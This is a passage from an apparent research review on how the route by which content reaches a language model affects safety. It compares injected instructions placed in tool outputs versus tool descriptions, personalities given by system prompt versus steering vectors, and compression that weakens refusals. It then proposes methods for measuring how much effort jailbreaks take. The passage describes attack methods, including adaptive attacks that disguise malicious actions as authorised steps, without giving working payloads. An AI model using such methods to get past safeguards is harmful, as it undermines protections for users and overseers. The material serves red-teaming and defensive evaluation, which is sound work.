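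#### Putting the refusal signal back

Nguyen and Lin tried adding something to the compressed vectors. Their method, Memory Steering, compresses each training prompt twice, once as it is and once with a short note saying that it breaks the AI's safety rules. The average difference between the two versions, Δ, shows how the vectors change when the text contains an explicit reason to refuse. For a new request, a small classifier estimates the probability p that each vector carries unsafe intent, and the system changes the vector m to

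m + α p Δ

Here α sets the strength. A harmless request has a low p, so it changes very little. Nguyen and Lin report that this method brought refusals back to nearly their normal rate without retraining the main model, which suggests that the model could still refuse but lacked the signal to do so. However, the protection depends on a classifier whose input comes from the attacker's text, so an adaptive attacker would look for wording that keeps p low.

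Compression can also work against attackers if engineers train the compressor for that purpose, as Li and colleagues did with SecurityLingua. ICAE was instead trained to preserve a text's content, and the refusal signal weakened even though the reconstructions were accurate.

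## What comparisons between routes have found

Success rates from separate attack studies are hard to compare because each study used its own models, requests and judges. A few studies keep some of these the same and change how the content reaches the model. They show how much the route can matter, though they don't test prompts generated from a user's history.

### The same text in two places

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested whether a hidden instruction works equally well in two parts of an agent's input. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. The agent uses tools to do what a user asks, while an attacker who controls one tool tries to make the agent do something else.

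The attack text appeared either in the tool's output, where an instruction hidden in an email or web page would usually arrive, or in the tool's description, which the model reads before deciding which tools to use. Everything else stayed the same, including the user's task, the attacker's goal and the automatic check for success.

The researchers tested 13 models. The table gives the attack success rate for six of them, averaged over the four sets of tasks.

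| Model | Text in tool output | Text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| All 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the second-safest of the 13 models when the text was in tool outputs, but the least safe when the same text was in tool descriptions. A developer who tested only tool outputs would therefore overestimate its safety.

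Thirteen models form 78 pairs, and 35 of those (44.9%) changed order when the text moved. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank in one test is a poor guide to its rank in the other. Some reversals involve nearly tied models, but Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 are far apart in both tests, in opposite order.

For most models, however, testing outputs alone missed little. Sakib and colleagues took the higher of the two rates for each set of tasks and subtracted the rate for outputs. The median difference across models was 1.4 percentage points. The mean was 9.1 points, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash (65.8) and GPT-5.4 (29.4); without them it was 2.1. The smallest differences may be noise, because some of the rates come from only 25 trials and random variation pushes up a measure that cannot be negative.

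#### What the result says about authority

Putting an instruction in a more trusted position doesn't automatically make it more effective. Only four of the 13 models were more vulnerable to text in tool descriptions than to text in tool outputs, and the average success rate was lower for descriptions. Tool descriptions are part of the agent's setup, so a model might trust them more than whatever a tool returns. The comparison is therefore a partial test of the argument, made by people who worry about generated prompts, that text gains authority when it moves to a more trusted position.

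The exceptions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, were the two models that best resisted text in tool results. Developers may have trained them to ignore instructions there, which is what the standard tests measure, without extending that training to descriptions. Sakib and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a model that resists attacks through tool results could still be vulnerable to attacks through a generated prompt.

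How well defences worked also depended on where the injected text was. In a test with three models on the banking tasks, repeating the user's request cut the success rate of attacks in outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks in descriptions rose slightly, from 51.1% to 54.6%. Spotlighting, which marks off untrusted text, made little difference in either place. A filter that withholds some tools from the model reduced both rates to zero, but the agent completed only 27.1% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 64.6% without the filter.

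#### What identical text leaves unmatched

The model always sees a tool's description, but it sees the output only if it calls the tool. The success rate for outputs is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(agent calls the tool) × P(agent obeys, if it has called the tool)

Suppose an agent obeys injected text 80% of the time when it reads it, whether the text is in a tool's description or its output, but calls the tool in only half of the trials. The attack would succeed in 80% of trials through the description and 40% through the output, because the agent reads the output only when it calls the tool. The attack's 0% success rate against GPT-5.4 over 403 trials could mean that the model ignored the instruction or that it seldom called the tool.

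The wording of the attack text may also suit a tool's description better than its output. The text presents the attacker's task as a step the agent must complete before the tool will work properly. That makes sense in a description, but an output arrives after the tool has already run. An attacker who wrote a separate text for each place might get different results. Sakib and colleagues found that the attacker's goal affected the models' behaviour even more than the position of the text.

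In a small repeat of the experiment outside AgentDojo, Gemini 3 Flash was again far more vulnerable to descriptions and GPT-4.1 to outputs. But Llama 3.3 70B, previously more vulnerable to outputs, was now more vulnerable to descriptions, with attack success rates of 25% for outputs and 75% for descriptions. These rates are rough because the test had only four scenarios, each run five times. Still, the change suggests that which of the two a model is more vulnerable to can depend on the setup.

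Within AgentDojo, the pattern was somewhat more stable. For each model, the researchers used three task sets to predict which place would be more dangerous in the fourth, and 76.9% of their predictions were correct. Always guessing "outputs" would have been correct 60% to 65% of the time, depending on how ties are counted.

The attacker controlled the tool in both versions, and so had the same access in each. In practice, anyone who can email a user may be able to put text into a tool's output, but changing the tool's description usually requires control of the tool. The study didn't measure effort, because it used one fixed template and didn't search for better wording.

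The study doesn't measure the risk of generated prompts. A generator changes both the wording and the position of an attacker's text, but neither place the study tested is a system prompt, and no component rewrites the text. The results do support testing generators separately, since a model's good record on one route was poor evidence of how it would do on another.

### The same personality by text and by vector

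In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared text with vectors as ways of giving models a personality. They gave models the same personalities in three ways, then sent them about 380 harmful requests, mostly from public benchmarks, on subjects such as cybercrime, violence and medical misuse. Nobody designed the personalities to produce harmful answers, so the results show how much personalisation can weaken safety when there is no attacker.

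The 25 personalities are based on the "Big Five" traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Some are high or low on a single trait, others combine several, and one is neutral. In the first method, a system prompt of about 50 words describes the personality. The second adds five harmless example conversations to that prompt. The third adds steering vectors to the model's activations at eight layers, without any description.

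The researchers computed each trait's vector from 200 pairs of sentences and scaled it to length 1. In each pair, one sentence showed the high end of the trait and the other showed the low end. For a personality with several traits, they added the vectors.

Llama Guard 3, an automated judge, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers across the 24 non-neutral personalities, with the neutral system prompt for comparison.

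| Model | Neutral prompt | Personality in prompt | Prompt plus examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Steering was by far the most dangerous method for Llama, but a plain system prompt was the most dangerous for the other three models. These results therefore don't support the claim that steering vectors are always more dangerous than text prompts.

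A system prompt with a short description of a careless, disorganised and impulsive person led to unsafe answers to between 35% and 47% of the requests, depending on the model. The description didn't mention safety or ask the model to break any rule, and an assistant that adapts its manner to each user could plausibly write something similar. But the researchers didn't try the same words in a user message, so the study doesn't show that the system prompt gave the description extra authority.

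The examples made the answers safer, especially for Llama and Gemma. Harmless examples seem to have this effect whatever personality they illustrate. When the researchers gave Llama five neutral examples and no personality, only 2.8% of its answers were unsafe.

#### When a harmless personality becomes dangerous

Some personalities that rarely led to unsafe answers when described in a system prompt often did so when applied as steering vectors. On Llama, a prompt describing someone organised, thorough, sympathetic and kind led to unsafe answers 3.7% of the time. Steering towards the same two traits, high conscientiousness and high agreeableness, raised the rate to 81.8%, the highest for any personality. For the careless personality, the rate was lower with steering (29.5%) than with a system prompt (41.4%).

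The individual contrasts on Llama are striking, but there is only weak evidence of a general pattern in which the personalities that are safest as text tend to be the most dangerous as vectors. On Llama, the correlation between the text and vector rankings was −0.37, where −1 would be a perfect reversal and 1 a perfect match. With only 24 personalities, a correlation that far from zero would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Gemma showed no reversal.

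The finding did appear in one other model. Li and colleagues also tested two models that reason at length before answering, using steering vectors at four times the normal strength. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the organised, kind personality led to unsafe answers 60.0% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the careless one. In a smaller test at normal strength, the rates were 51.2% and 33.8%. The second model, QwQ-32B, showed no clear pattern.

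These results undermine the practice of checking a personalised system by reading the description it was built from. A reviewer could reasonably approve "organised, thorough, sympathetic, kind" as a system prompt, but that approval would provide very little evidence that a vector computed from the same description is safe.

### Was the steering stronger than the prompt?

There is no natural way to judge whether a paragraph and a vector are equally strong, a problem that Sakib and colleagues didn't have. If the steering was stronger than the prompt, its effect on safety may be weak evidence about vectors in general.

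Li and colleagues compared how strongly system prompts and steering brought out the intended personality traits in Llama. They asked it 50 everyday questions under each method and had another model rate the answers. Of the five steering strengths they tried, the one used in the main experiment came closest to the system prompt, on average over three personalities. They also tested steering at a quarter of that strength on five personalities. This caused fewer unsafe answers overall than the prompts did, but the organised, kind personality was still no safer than the careless one.

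Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, steered a model towards different traits and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100. Their results show that these ratings are a poor measure of this personality, because most assistants are already organised and kind.

| Trait | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
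| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Adding more of the "dependable" vector hardly changed the score, so a judge who saw only the answers couldn't tell weak steering from strong. Matching the strength of steering to a prompt this way works for carelessness, but not well for the personality on which the main claim of *Persona Non Grata* depends. The two papers extracted their vectors differently, so scores from one may not apply exactly to the other.

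The steering strength may also have been poorly chosen for the other models. Li and colleagues added vectors of the same length to all four, but a shift that disrupts one model may be too small to matter in another. On Gemma, steering produced unsafe answers 9.5% to 11.7% of the time, depending on the personality, close to the neutral prompt's 10.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that Gemma's safety training is robust to this kind of steering, but the vectors may also have been too weak to have an effect, since the match with prompts was checked only on Llama. They used stronger vectors on the two reasoning models so that the effects would be measurable.

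The study shows that a vector can remove most of a model's refusals while the same personality described in text leaves them almost intact. It can't show which method is more dangerous in general or which models resist steering best. Its results give some support to both sides, because vectors had effects that nobody would predict from the words, but ordinary text did more harm on three of the four main models.

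### How much harm needs no attacker

A steering vector could weaken refusals because it happens to point away from the model's refusal direction, or because any large change to the activations disrupts safety training. The results for single traits on Llama help distinguish these explanations. The last column gives the cosine between the vector for the high end of each trait and the refusal direction, so a negative value means the vector points away from refusal.

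| Trait | High, in prompt | Low, in prompt | High, steered | Low, steered | Cosine with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 10.5% | 10.8% | 81.0% | 40.7% | −0.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.4% | 41.4% | 77.2% | 29.5% | −0.16 |
| Extraversion | 5.6% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 62.5% | −0.03 |
| Agreeableness | 2.7% | 11.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% | −0.11 |
| Neuroticism | 31.3% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 62.5% | +0.08 |

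For every trait except extraversion, whose cosine is close to zero, the end that points away from refusal was more dangerous. This is why steering towards conscientiousness was so dangerous, and why an anxious personality was the safest when applied as a vector, even though it was fairly dangerous when written as text.

But direction can't be the whole explanation. All ten vectors raised the rate above the 3.3% for the neutral prompt, and nine raised it to at least 29.5%. The vector for the low end of a trait is the vector for the high end with its sign reversed, so if one points away from refusal, the other points towards it and should make the model safer than normal. Some of the harm therefore seems to come from disturbing the activations at all. Testing random vectors of the same length would show how much.

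This also affects the check for poisoned vectors that Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested, which rejected any vector pointing more than slightly away from refusal (a cosine of 0.10 in that direction). The conscientiousness vector would fail it on average, though nobody had tampered with it. The vector for low conscientiousness would pass, but it led to unsafe answers 29.5% of the time. A check based on direction alone can therefore reject untampered vectors and approve harmful ones.

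Li and colleagues cite 2026 work by Xiong and colleagues as evidence that steering for harmless purposes can have unintended effects on safety. If a generator accidentally weakens refusals, as the compressors that Nguyen and Lin tested did, a user can exploit this just by making a harmful request.

#### A case where refusals survived

Steering doesn't always weaken refusals, even on the same model. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) steered three models towards traits such as minimising distress, encouraging avoidance and reinforcing paranoia, to make them give bad support to people in distress. They then tested the models on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests and on 112 long conversations about mental health. Another model scored each reply in the conversations from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

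The table compares each model without steering and with the stronger of two steering settings.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Average score in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.19% → 0.38% | 3.7 → 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.38% → 0.19% | 4.1 → 2.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.38% → 1.35% | 4.6 → 1.8 |

The first column shows almost no loss of safety. The number of requests rose from two to seven for Qwen3 14B and fell from 28 to one for Llama. But the conversations became much worse for all three models. Less coherent answers may explain some of that decline, especially for the smallest model, whose coherence score fell from 92.9 to 41.9 out of 100. Llama's score fell only from 95.0 to 83.6, so its poor replies are better evidence that the steering had its intended effect.

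Li and colleagues steered the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and it gave unsafe answers 61.8% of the time. The two studies used different requests, but Llama was fairly safe on both sets without steering. The method is one likely reason for the different results. Chia and colleagues removed the parts of each vector that lay outside the main directions in which the model's activations normally vary, and chose settings that kept the answers reasonably coherent. They also applied each vector at a single layer, whereas Li and colleagues changed eight.

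The choice of traits may matter too. One trait, "inadequate crisis response", includes repeatedly telling a user that the assistant can't help. Steering towards it could make a model refuse more often, so that it answers fewer harmful requests but is also less helpful to someone in distress.

The study compares steered models with unsteered ones and doesn't include personalities written as text, so it can't be used to rank the two routes. It is evidence that changing a model's activations doesn't necessarily remove its refusals. It also shows that a test made only of forbidden requests can miss serious harm. A company that tested these models only on AdvBench would have concluded that steering had left them safe.

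#### When the user's message sets the strength

In most steering experiments, the researchers choose the vectors and their strengths. *PERSONA* also includes a system that chooses the strengths automatically, which makes that system a prompt generator in the broad sense. Before each reply, the model uses a description of its character and the user's latest message to predict an adjustment between −2 and 2 for each of the Big Five traits. The system ignores adjustments between −0.5 and 0.5, inclusive, multiplies each remaining one by its trait's vector, and adds the results to the activations.

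The user can therefore influence the activations by typing, but only through five numbers. If the system rounded each number to one of five whole values, there would be 5⁵ = 3,125 possible settings, few enough for a developer to test them all on a sample of harmful requests. The Llama results are a good reason to do so, because a harmless-looking setting such as high conscientiousness could be one of the worst.

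Feng and colleagues found that some traits resist steering. Even at strength 2, the score for self-interest reached only 20.8, which they attribute to safety training. This offers only limited reassurance, because a model that resists an unpleasant trait may still comply with harmful requests, and the most dangerous personality on Llama was a pleasant one.

### The comparisons side by side

The last two rows of the table cover comparisons described earlier, which also kept the models and requests the same while changing the route.

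| What changed | Access assumed | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack text in a tool's output or description (Sakib and colleagues) | Control of one tool | 44.9% of model pairs changed order | The model sees the output only if it calls the tool |
| Personality in a system prompt or by steering (Li and colleagues) | Control of the system prompt, or of the activations | Steering was worse on one of four main models, prompts on three | Strength was matched only on Llama, and imperfectly |
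| Harmful support traits, with or without steering (Chia and colleagues) | Control of the activations | Refusals mostly survived, but replies to distressed users became worse | One trait may encourage refusals |
| Harmful request as text or compressed vectors (Nguyen and Lin) | Text sent through a compressor | Refusals fell in all 12 comparisons | Fewer refusals may not mean more useful harmful answers |
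| Altered embeddings or swapped tokens (PEO) | The model's weights, and for PEO the ability to insert embeddings | Altered embeddings did best on all four models | PEO had up to four attempts per request, the token search one |

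## How to test which route is easier to attack

None of the comparisons so far fully controlled how hard the attacker worked. To show that one route is easier than another, researchers have to measure effort as well as success.

A route's difficulty can be defined as the effort an attacker needs to reach a stated success rate with stated access. For example, an attacker without the model's weights might need 40 queries per request to break half of the requests tested. A 60% success rate alone isn't enough to describe difficulty, because it leaves out the attacker's effort and access.

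### Units of cost

Queries are the easiest part of an attacker's effort to count. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports the average number of queries per successful jailbreak on AdvBench. Its own method, SLIP, needed 7.9, two methods that spread the request over several turns needed 9.5 and 11.7, and two that repeatedly revise a single message needed 26.4 and 35.3. These counts are not fully comparable, because SLIP's includes calls that repair badly formatted output but excludes calls to the judges, while the others include calls to the model that writes the attacks. With a prompt generator, each attempt may call both the generator and the main model, so a study should count those calls separately.

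An attacker who uses gradients may send few queries to the live system and do most of the work on their own hardware. In that case, computation is the better measure. *FlashRT* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard token search took 2,736.9 seconds and 164.8 GB of graphics memory on one set of long documents. A faster version took 1,039.5 seconds and 53.7 GB, and succeeded more often. The attack became 2.6 times faster although the model was no weaker, so the measured computation may partly reflect inefficient software. The computation required also increases with the length of the text, which matters for generators that read a long history.

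Measuring an attack in expert hours counts the time spent thinking, which measures of queries and computation leave out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, asks its experts to find universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes on one and over 7 hours on the other, roughly 40 times as long.

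The expert who needed 10 minutes used a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour attack was new. If someone published the new attack, the next person might need only minutes. A study should report the effort needed to discover an attack separately from the effort needed to repeat it.

The expert time needed for a jailbreak also depends on the type of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI more recently took 6 hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5. There seems to be no comparable figure for an attack through a prompt generator.

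Some generators also make the attacker wait. If a service rebuilds its memory every 24 hours, as the older form of Claude's memory does, one account allows one attempt per day. A hundred attempts would take more than three months with one account, or a single day with 100 accounts. The useful measure is the number of sessions before the effect appears, but nobody seems to have published it for a generator. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) and *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) count the turns before a model fails, but only within one conversation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* also counts wrong answers rather than harmful ones.

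The resources an attack requires, such as queries and expertise, can't be combined into one score that holds for every attacker. An attacker with stolen accounts may have plenty of queries but little expertise, while a research team may have plenty of expertise but few queries. If one route requires less of every resource, it is easier for everyone. Otherwise, which route is easier depends on the resources the attacker has.

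### Attacks that never succeed

Every experiment has a budget, and some attacks will still be failing when it runs out. Statisticians call these runs censored, because the effort needed to succeed is known only to exceed the budget.

Leaving out the censored runs, which reached the query limit before the attack succeeded, makes a route look easier to attack than it is. Suppose an attack breaks 40 of 100 goals after an average of 20 queries, and fails on the other 60 after 100 queries each. The attacker used 40 × 20 + 60 × 100 = 6,800 queries in total, which is 170 per success rather than 20. *X-CAL* (2021), a paper on predicting failure times, explains that the cases that fail before the cutoff (here, the goals the attack breaks) are not representative of all cases, so an estimate based only on them is biased.

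Survival analysis measures how long it takes for an event to happen, and was developed largely for medical questions such as how long patients live after treatment. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to jailbreaks. The paper's attack, STING, splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and pursues them over a conversation. It can try up to 10 strategies per task, with up to 10 turns each, and stops when one succeeds. The researchers ran it on 176 prompts, built from 44 harmful tasks, and recorded how many strategies it needed for each.

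They plotted the results with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which works out the share of goals that survive each stage among those still in the test, then multiplies the shares. Suppose an attacker breaks 20 of 100 goals in the first ten tries. The service then suspends the accounts used for 30 of the remaining goals, which ends those runs. In the next ten tries, the attacker breaks 10 of the 50 goals that are left. The estimated share still unbroken is

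80/100 × 40/50 = 0.64

so the attack breaks 36% of goals within 20 tries. Counting the suspended runs as failures would give 30%, and dropping them would give 43%. The estimate of 36% assumes that suspension had nothing to do with how close the attack was to success. If the service suspends accounts because an attack is starting to work, the estimate will be too high or too low, depending on what would have happened next.

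Two routes can reach the same final success rate at very different speeds. Talokar and colleagues measure this with Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, which adds up the cumulative share of goals broken after each strategy. If an attack breaks 60% of goals with the first strategy and none after that, the total over ten strategies is 10 × 0.6 = 6. If it breaks the same 60% only with the tenth strategy, the total is 0.6.

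To compare conditions, they used a Cox model, which estimates how much a condition multiplies the chance that the next attempt at a harmful task succeeds when all earlier attempts have failed. For one model, Qwen3-Next, the multiplier for attacks in Telugu instead of English was between 0.44 and 0.74. The calculation compares each task only with itself in another language, so differences between tasks don't distort it. A study of generators could compare routes instead of languages. However, the usual Cox model assumes that the multiplier stays the same throughout, which would be wrong for a generator that has no effect until the second session. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, describes the log-rank test as a way to test whether two groups have equal survival curves. This test doesn't estimate a single multiplier, but it too can miss a difference when the curves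 cross.

#### Predicting a larger budget

If every try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If an attack on one route has a 1% chance of success per try, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. At 0.2% per try, the chance is 18%, and the attacker would need 500 tries, five times as many, to reach 63%. Both routes would look almost perfectly safe in a test that tried each one only once.

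The formula is useful for planning but overestimates how much real attackers gain by trying repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for hidden instructions aimed at Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

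The gap arises because some goals are much harder than others. In an extreme case from *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), an attack on a defended Llama model succeeded in 2.9% of single tries but broke only 6% of goals within 100 tries, while the formula predicts 95%. To project results beyond 100 tries, the paper assumes that some share of goals will never break and that success rates vary among the rest. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) warns that at very large budgets, the curve for any fixed set of requests depends on its single hardest request, so a longer run on a small set provides little evidence about requests in general.

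Repeated attempts can also produce fewer and fewer successes when the attacker learns from each failure. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, the first step of the tree search produced 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5, and the number had fallen sharply by the third step.

Researchers should measure each route's success rate across different numbers of tries, because the ranking can change. *Depth, Not Breadth* compared one attack with Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered copies of a request. Against one set of defences, the attack succeeded more often than Best-of-N on a single try (26.3% vs 6.3%) but less often after 100 tries (58% vs 78%).

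### One experiment with seven arms

Each arm, or condition, of the comparison below uses the same main model, harmful goals, judge and budget, and includes the developer's fixed system prompt. In every arm except the user-message arm, the user's message is just the plain harmful request, so any success must come from what the arm adds to the fixed prompt.

| Arm | What the attacker controls | What the main model receives besides the fixed prompt |
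|---|---|---|
| 1. User message | The whole message | The attack |
| 2. Pasted text | Text in the system prompt | That text and the plain request |
| 3. Text generator | Text that the generator reads | A text prompt and the plain request |
| 4. Soft generator | Text that the generator reads | A soft prompt and the plain request |
| 5. Free vectors | Every number in the soft prompt | That soft prompt and the plain request |
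| 6. Random vectors | Nothing | A random soft prompt of equal size and the plain request |
| 7. Benign users | Nothing | Prompts generated from ordinary users' text and the plain request |

To test the claim about authority, researchers should compare attacks in the user message with attacks in pasted text. They should first put identical words in both places, as Sakib and colleagues did, to isolate the effect of position. They should then let the attacker improve the text separately for each place to show what a real attacker could gain.

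The difference in attack success rates between pasted text and the text generator shows the effect of rewriting. If attacks achieve 50% of their goals through pasted text and 10% through the generator, rewriting stops most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If attacks succeed more often through the generator, it may be turning clumsy input into more effective instructions.

Comparing the two generators shows whether vectors are more dangerous than text when the attacker can only type. This comparison is the hardest to keep fair because the generators differ in more than their output. Engineers should build both from the same base model, train them on the same user histories, and check that they personalise ordinary answers about equally well.

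By the inequality used earlier, the best attack with free vectors is at least as strong as the best attack through the soft generator. A gradient search may still miss good vectors, so it should also start from the best soft prompts found through the generator. If the free-vector arm still does worse on the same goals, something is wrong with the experiment. If it does much better, either the generator cannot produce most harmful vectors or the attacker has not yet found the text that produces them.

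Replacing the generated prompts with random vectors shows how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model. The random vectors need to match those in the generated prompts in number and typical length, because a larger disturbance may do more damage. If they weaken refusals as much as the attacker's text does, the attacker's choice of words adds little.

Prompts from benign users, drawn from real or realistic histories, should go through both generators to show what each does when nobody is attacking it. The compressors that Nguyen and Lin tested weakened refusals without any search, so a soft generator could have a high success rate even with benign users. Subtracting that rate from the attacker's success rate gives the attacker's own contribution.

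All of these comparisons need a baseline in which the model receives the fixed prompt and the plain request as many times as the attacker gets tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 2 gave no successful answer to any of 50 plain requests when asked once. When they repeated each request 100 times with identical wording, a judge that read the answers found at least one success for half of the requests. A study that compared 100 attempts on a new route with a single plain request would wrongly attribute this increase to the route.

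The design covers a user attacking their own assistant. To test an outsider's attack, researchers should run the first arm with the attack hidden in a document or email. To test persistence, they can plant the text in one session and make the harmful request after one, five and twenty more sessions. The results would provide the missing figures on how many sessions pass before the effect appears and how long it lasts.

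### Adapting the attack to each route

The user message, the pasted text and the two generators each need a black-box and a white-box test. Some products let users read their memory summary, which would help black-box attackers see what survived rewriting. White-box attackers should have the weights of both the generator and the main model. Gradients help little against the text generator, so white-box attackers may have to run it privately many times instead.

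Reusing one attack on every route would make the route it was designed for look easier to attack. Nasr and colleagues showed how much tests with unadapted attacks can mislead. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical model for the black-box tests. Its attacker knows how a defence works but has no access to the model's weights, and gets up to 10 rounds of feedback to improve a misleading pop-up on a web page. Under these limits, the attacks made web agents complete the harmful action about 92% of the time, averaged over the defences. The researchers also recorded whether the agent reached the attacker's page and whether it interacted with that page. A test of generators could similarly record whether the attacker's meaning survives in the generated prompt, whether the model stops refusing, and whether the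 answer is useful. Nobody can read soft prompts, so a test of them could record only the last two.

#### A protocol from another kind of defence

Narisetty and colleagues set out a protocol for testing "out-of-band" defences, in which code outside the model controls what an agent may do. The protocol specifies which systems to test and what each possible result would mean. The attacker knows the policy and may optimise text to get around it, fake the labels that record where data came from, try to trick the user into approving an action, or look for information leaks. The measurements include attack success, performance on ordinary tasks, how often the system asks the user for approval, and the extra computation required.

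The first test was on Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of permitted actions. The checks are ordinary code, but a language model writes the list and can extend it after reading tool results. That model is similar to a prompt generator, because it turns untrusted text into rules that govern the agent. The adaptive attack therefore disguised a malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get the model to permit it.

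The researchers used Qwen2.5 7B as the agent on three of AgentDojo's sets of tasks and repeated the whole test three times.

| Condition | Attack success | Ordinary task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

A study of prompt generators could use the same structure with few changes. The attacker would know the generator's instructions and, in the white-box tests, its weights. Measures of ordinary performance would include how well the assistant reflects the user's preferences. Stating what the possible outcomes would mean before running the test may be the most valuable part of the protocol, because it prevents the researchers from finding a favourable interpretation afterwards.

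#### Goals the attacker has not seen

An attack tuned on the same goals used to score it can exploit quirks of those goals. The researchers should let the attacker develop methods on one set of goals, say 100, and then run the final test on about 300 new ones.

The final test has two versions, which measure different threats. The attacker can either use the same method to search again for each new goal or reuse the exact same text. Reuse matters especially for generators, because a stored memory or soft prompt stays in place while the requests change. Suppose finding one text that weakens refusals in general takes 10,000 queries, while finding a message for a single request takes 50. The general text then requires fewer queries in total for anyone who wants answers to more than 200 requests.

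### How many goals the experiment needs

Suppose the true success rates of two routes are 20% and 30%, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. With different goals in each arm, the approximate number per arm is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 comes from the chosen 80% and 5%. This gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 goals per arm. Fifty goals, the number in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, would reliably separate 20% only from about 45%. Well-defended models need larger tests still, since distinguishing 2% from 4% takes about 1,140 goals per arm.

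Using the same goals in every arm can reduce these numbers a lot. A goal that both routes break, or that neither breaks, says nothing about which is better. Let b be the share of goals that only the better route breaks, and c the share that only the other breaks. The approximate number of goals is then

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If b is 12% and c is 2%, the difference between the routes is still 10 points, but about 100 goals are enough. This smaller number is enough only if both routes tend to succeed on the same goals. If their successes are unrelated, b is 24% and c is 14%, and the formula gives 290 again. Researchers won't know b and c in advance, so planning for about 300 goals is safer.

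Testing several contrasts also increases the chance of a false alarm. If the 5% risk is split equally among six contrasts, the unpaired test needs about 450 goals per arm. Choosing one or two main contrasts in advance and treating the others as exploratory requires fewer goals.

Trying each of 50 goals a hundred times gives 5,000 answers, but it doesn't replace testing more goals. Repeating the whole experiment has a similar limit. The three runs of the Progent test varied little, which shows that the result was reproducible on those tasks but gives little evidence of how it would change on others.

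#### What pairing reveals about combined risk

Pairing also provides the figure that the earlier formula for combined risk needs. Suppose that, on 300 goals, the user message breaks 60 and the text generator breaks 45, of which 30 are new. Then p is 60/300 = 20%, and q, the generator's success rate on the goals that the user message didn't break, is 30/240 = 12.5%. The combined rate is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.30

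Separate success rates of 20% and 15% could combine to anything from 20% to 35%, depending on how much they overlap.

However, trying both routes takes twice as many attempts, so the fair comparison is with a user-message attack that gets the same total. If doubling the attempts on that route also raises its success rate to 30%, the generator gives the attacker another option but no measurable advantage.

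### Judge error

The method used to judge success can change the result more than the attack does. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They counted 96.0% of cases as successes when they checked only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model assessed whether the answers were specific and convincing. They also examined 50 answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

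Soft prompts could cause the same problem, because a disturbed model may produce fluent nonsense that contains no refusal. If a judge accepts a share T of real successes and a share F of failures, and the true success rate is s, it reports

reported rate = T × s + F × (1 − s)

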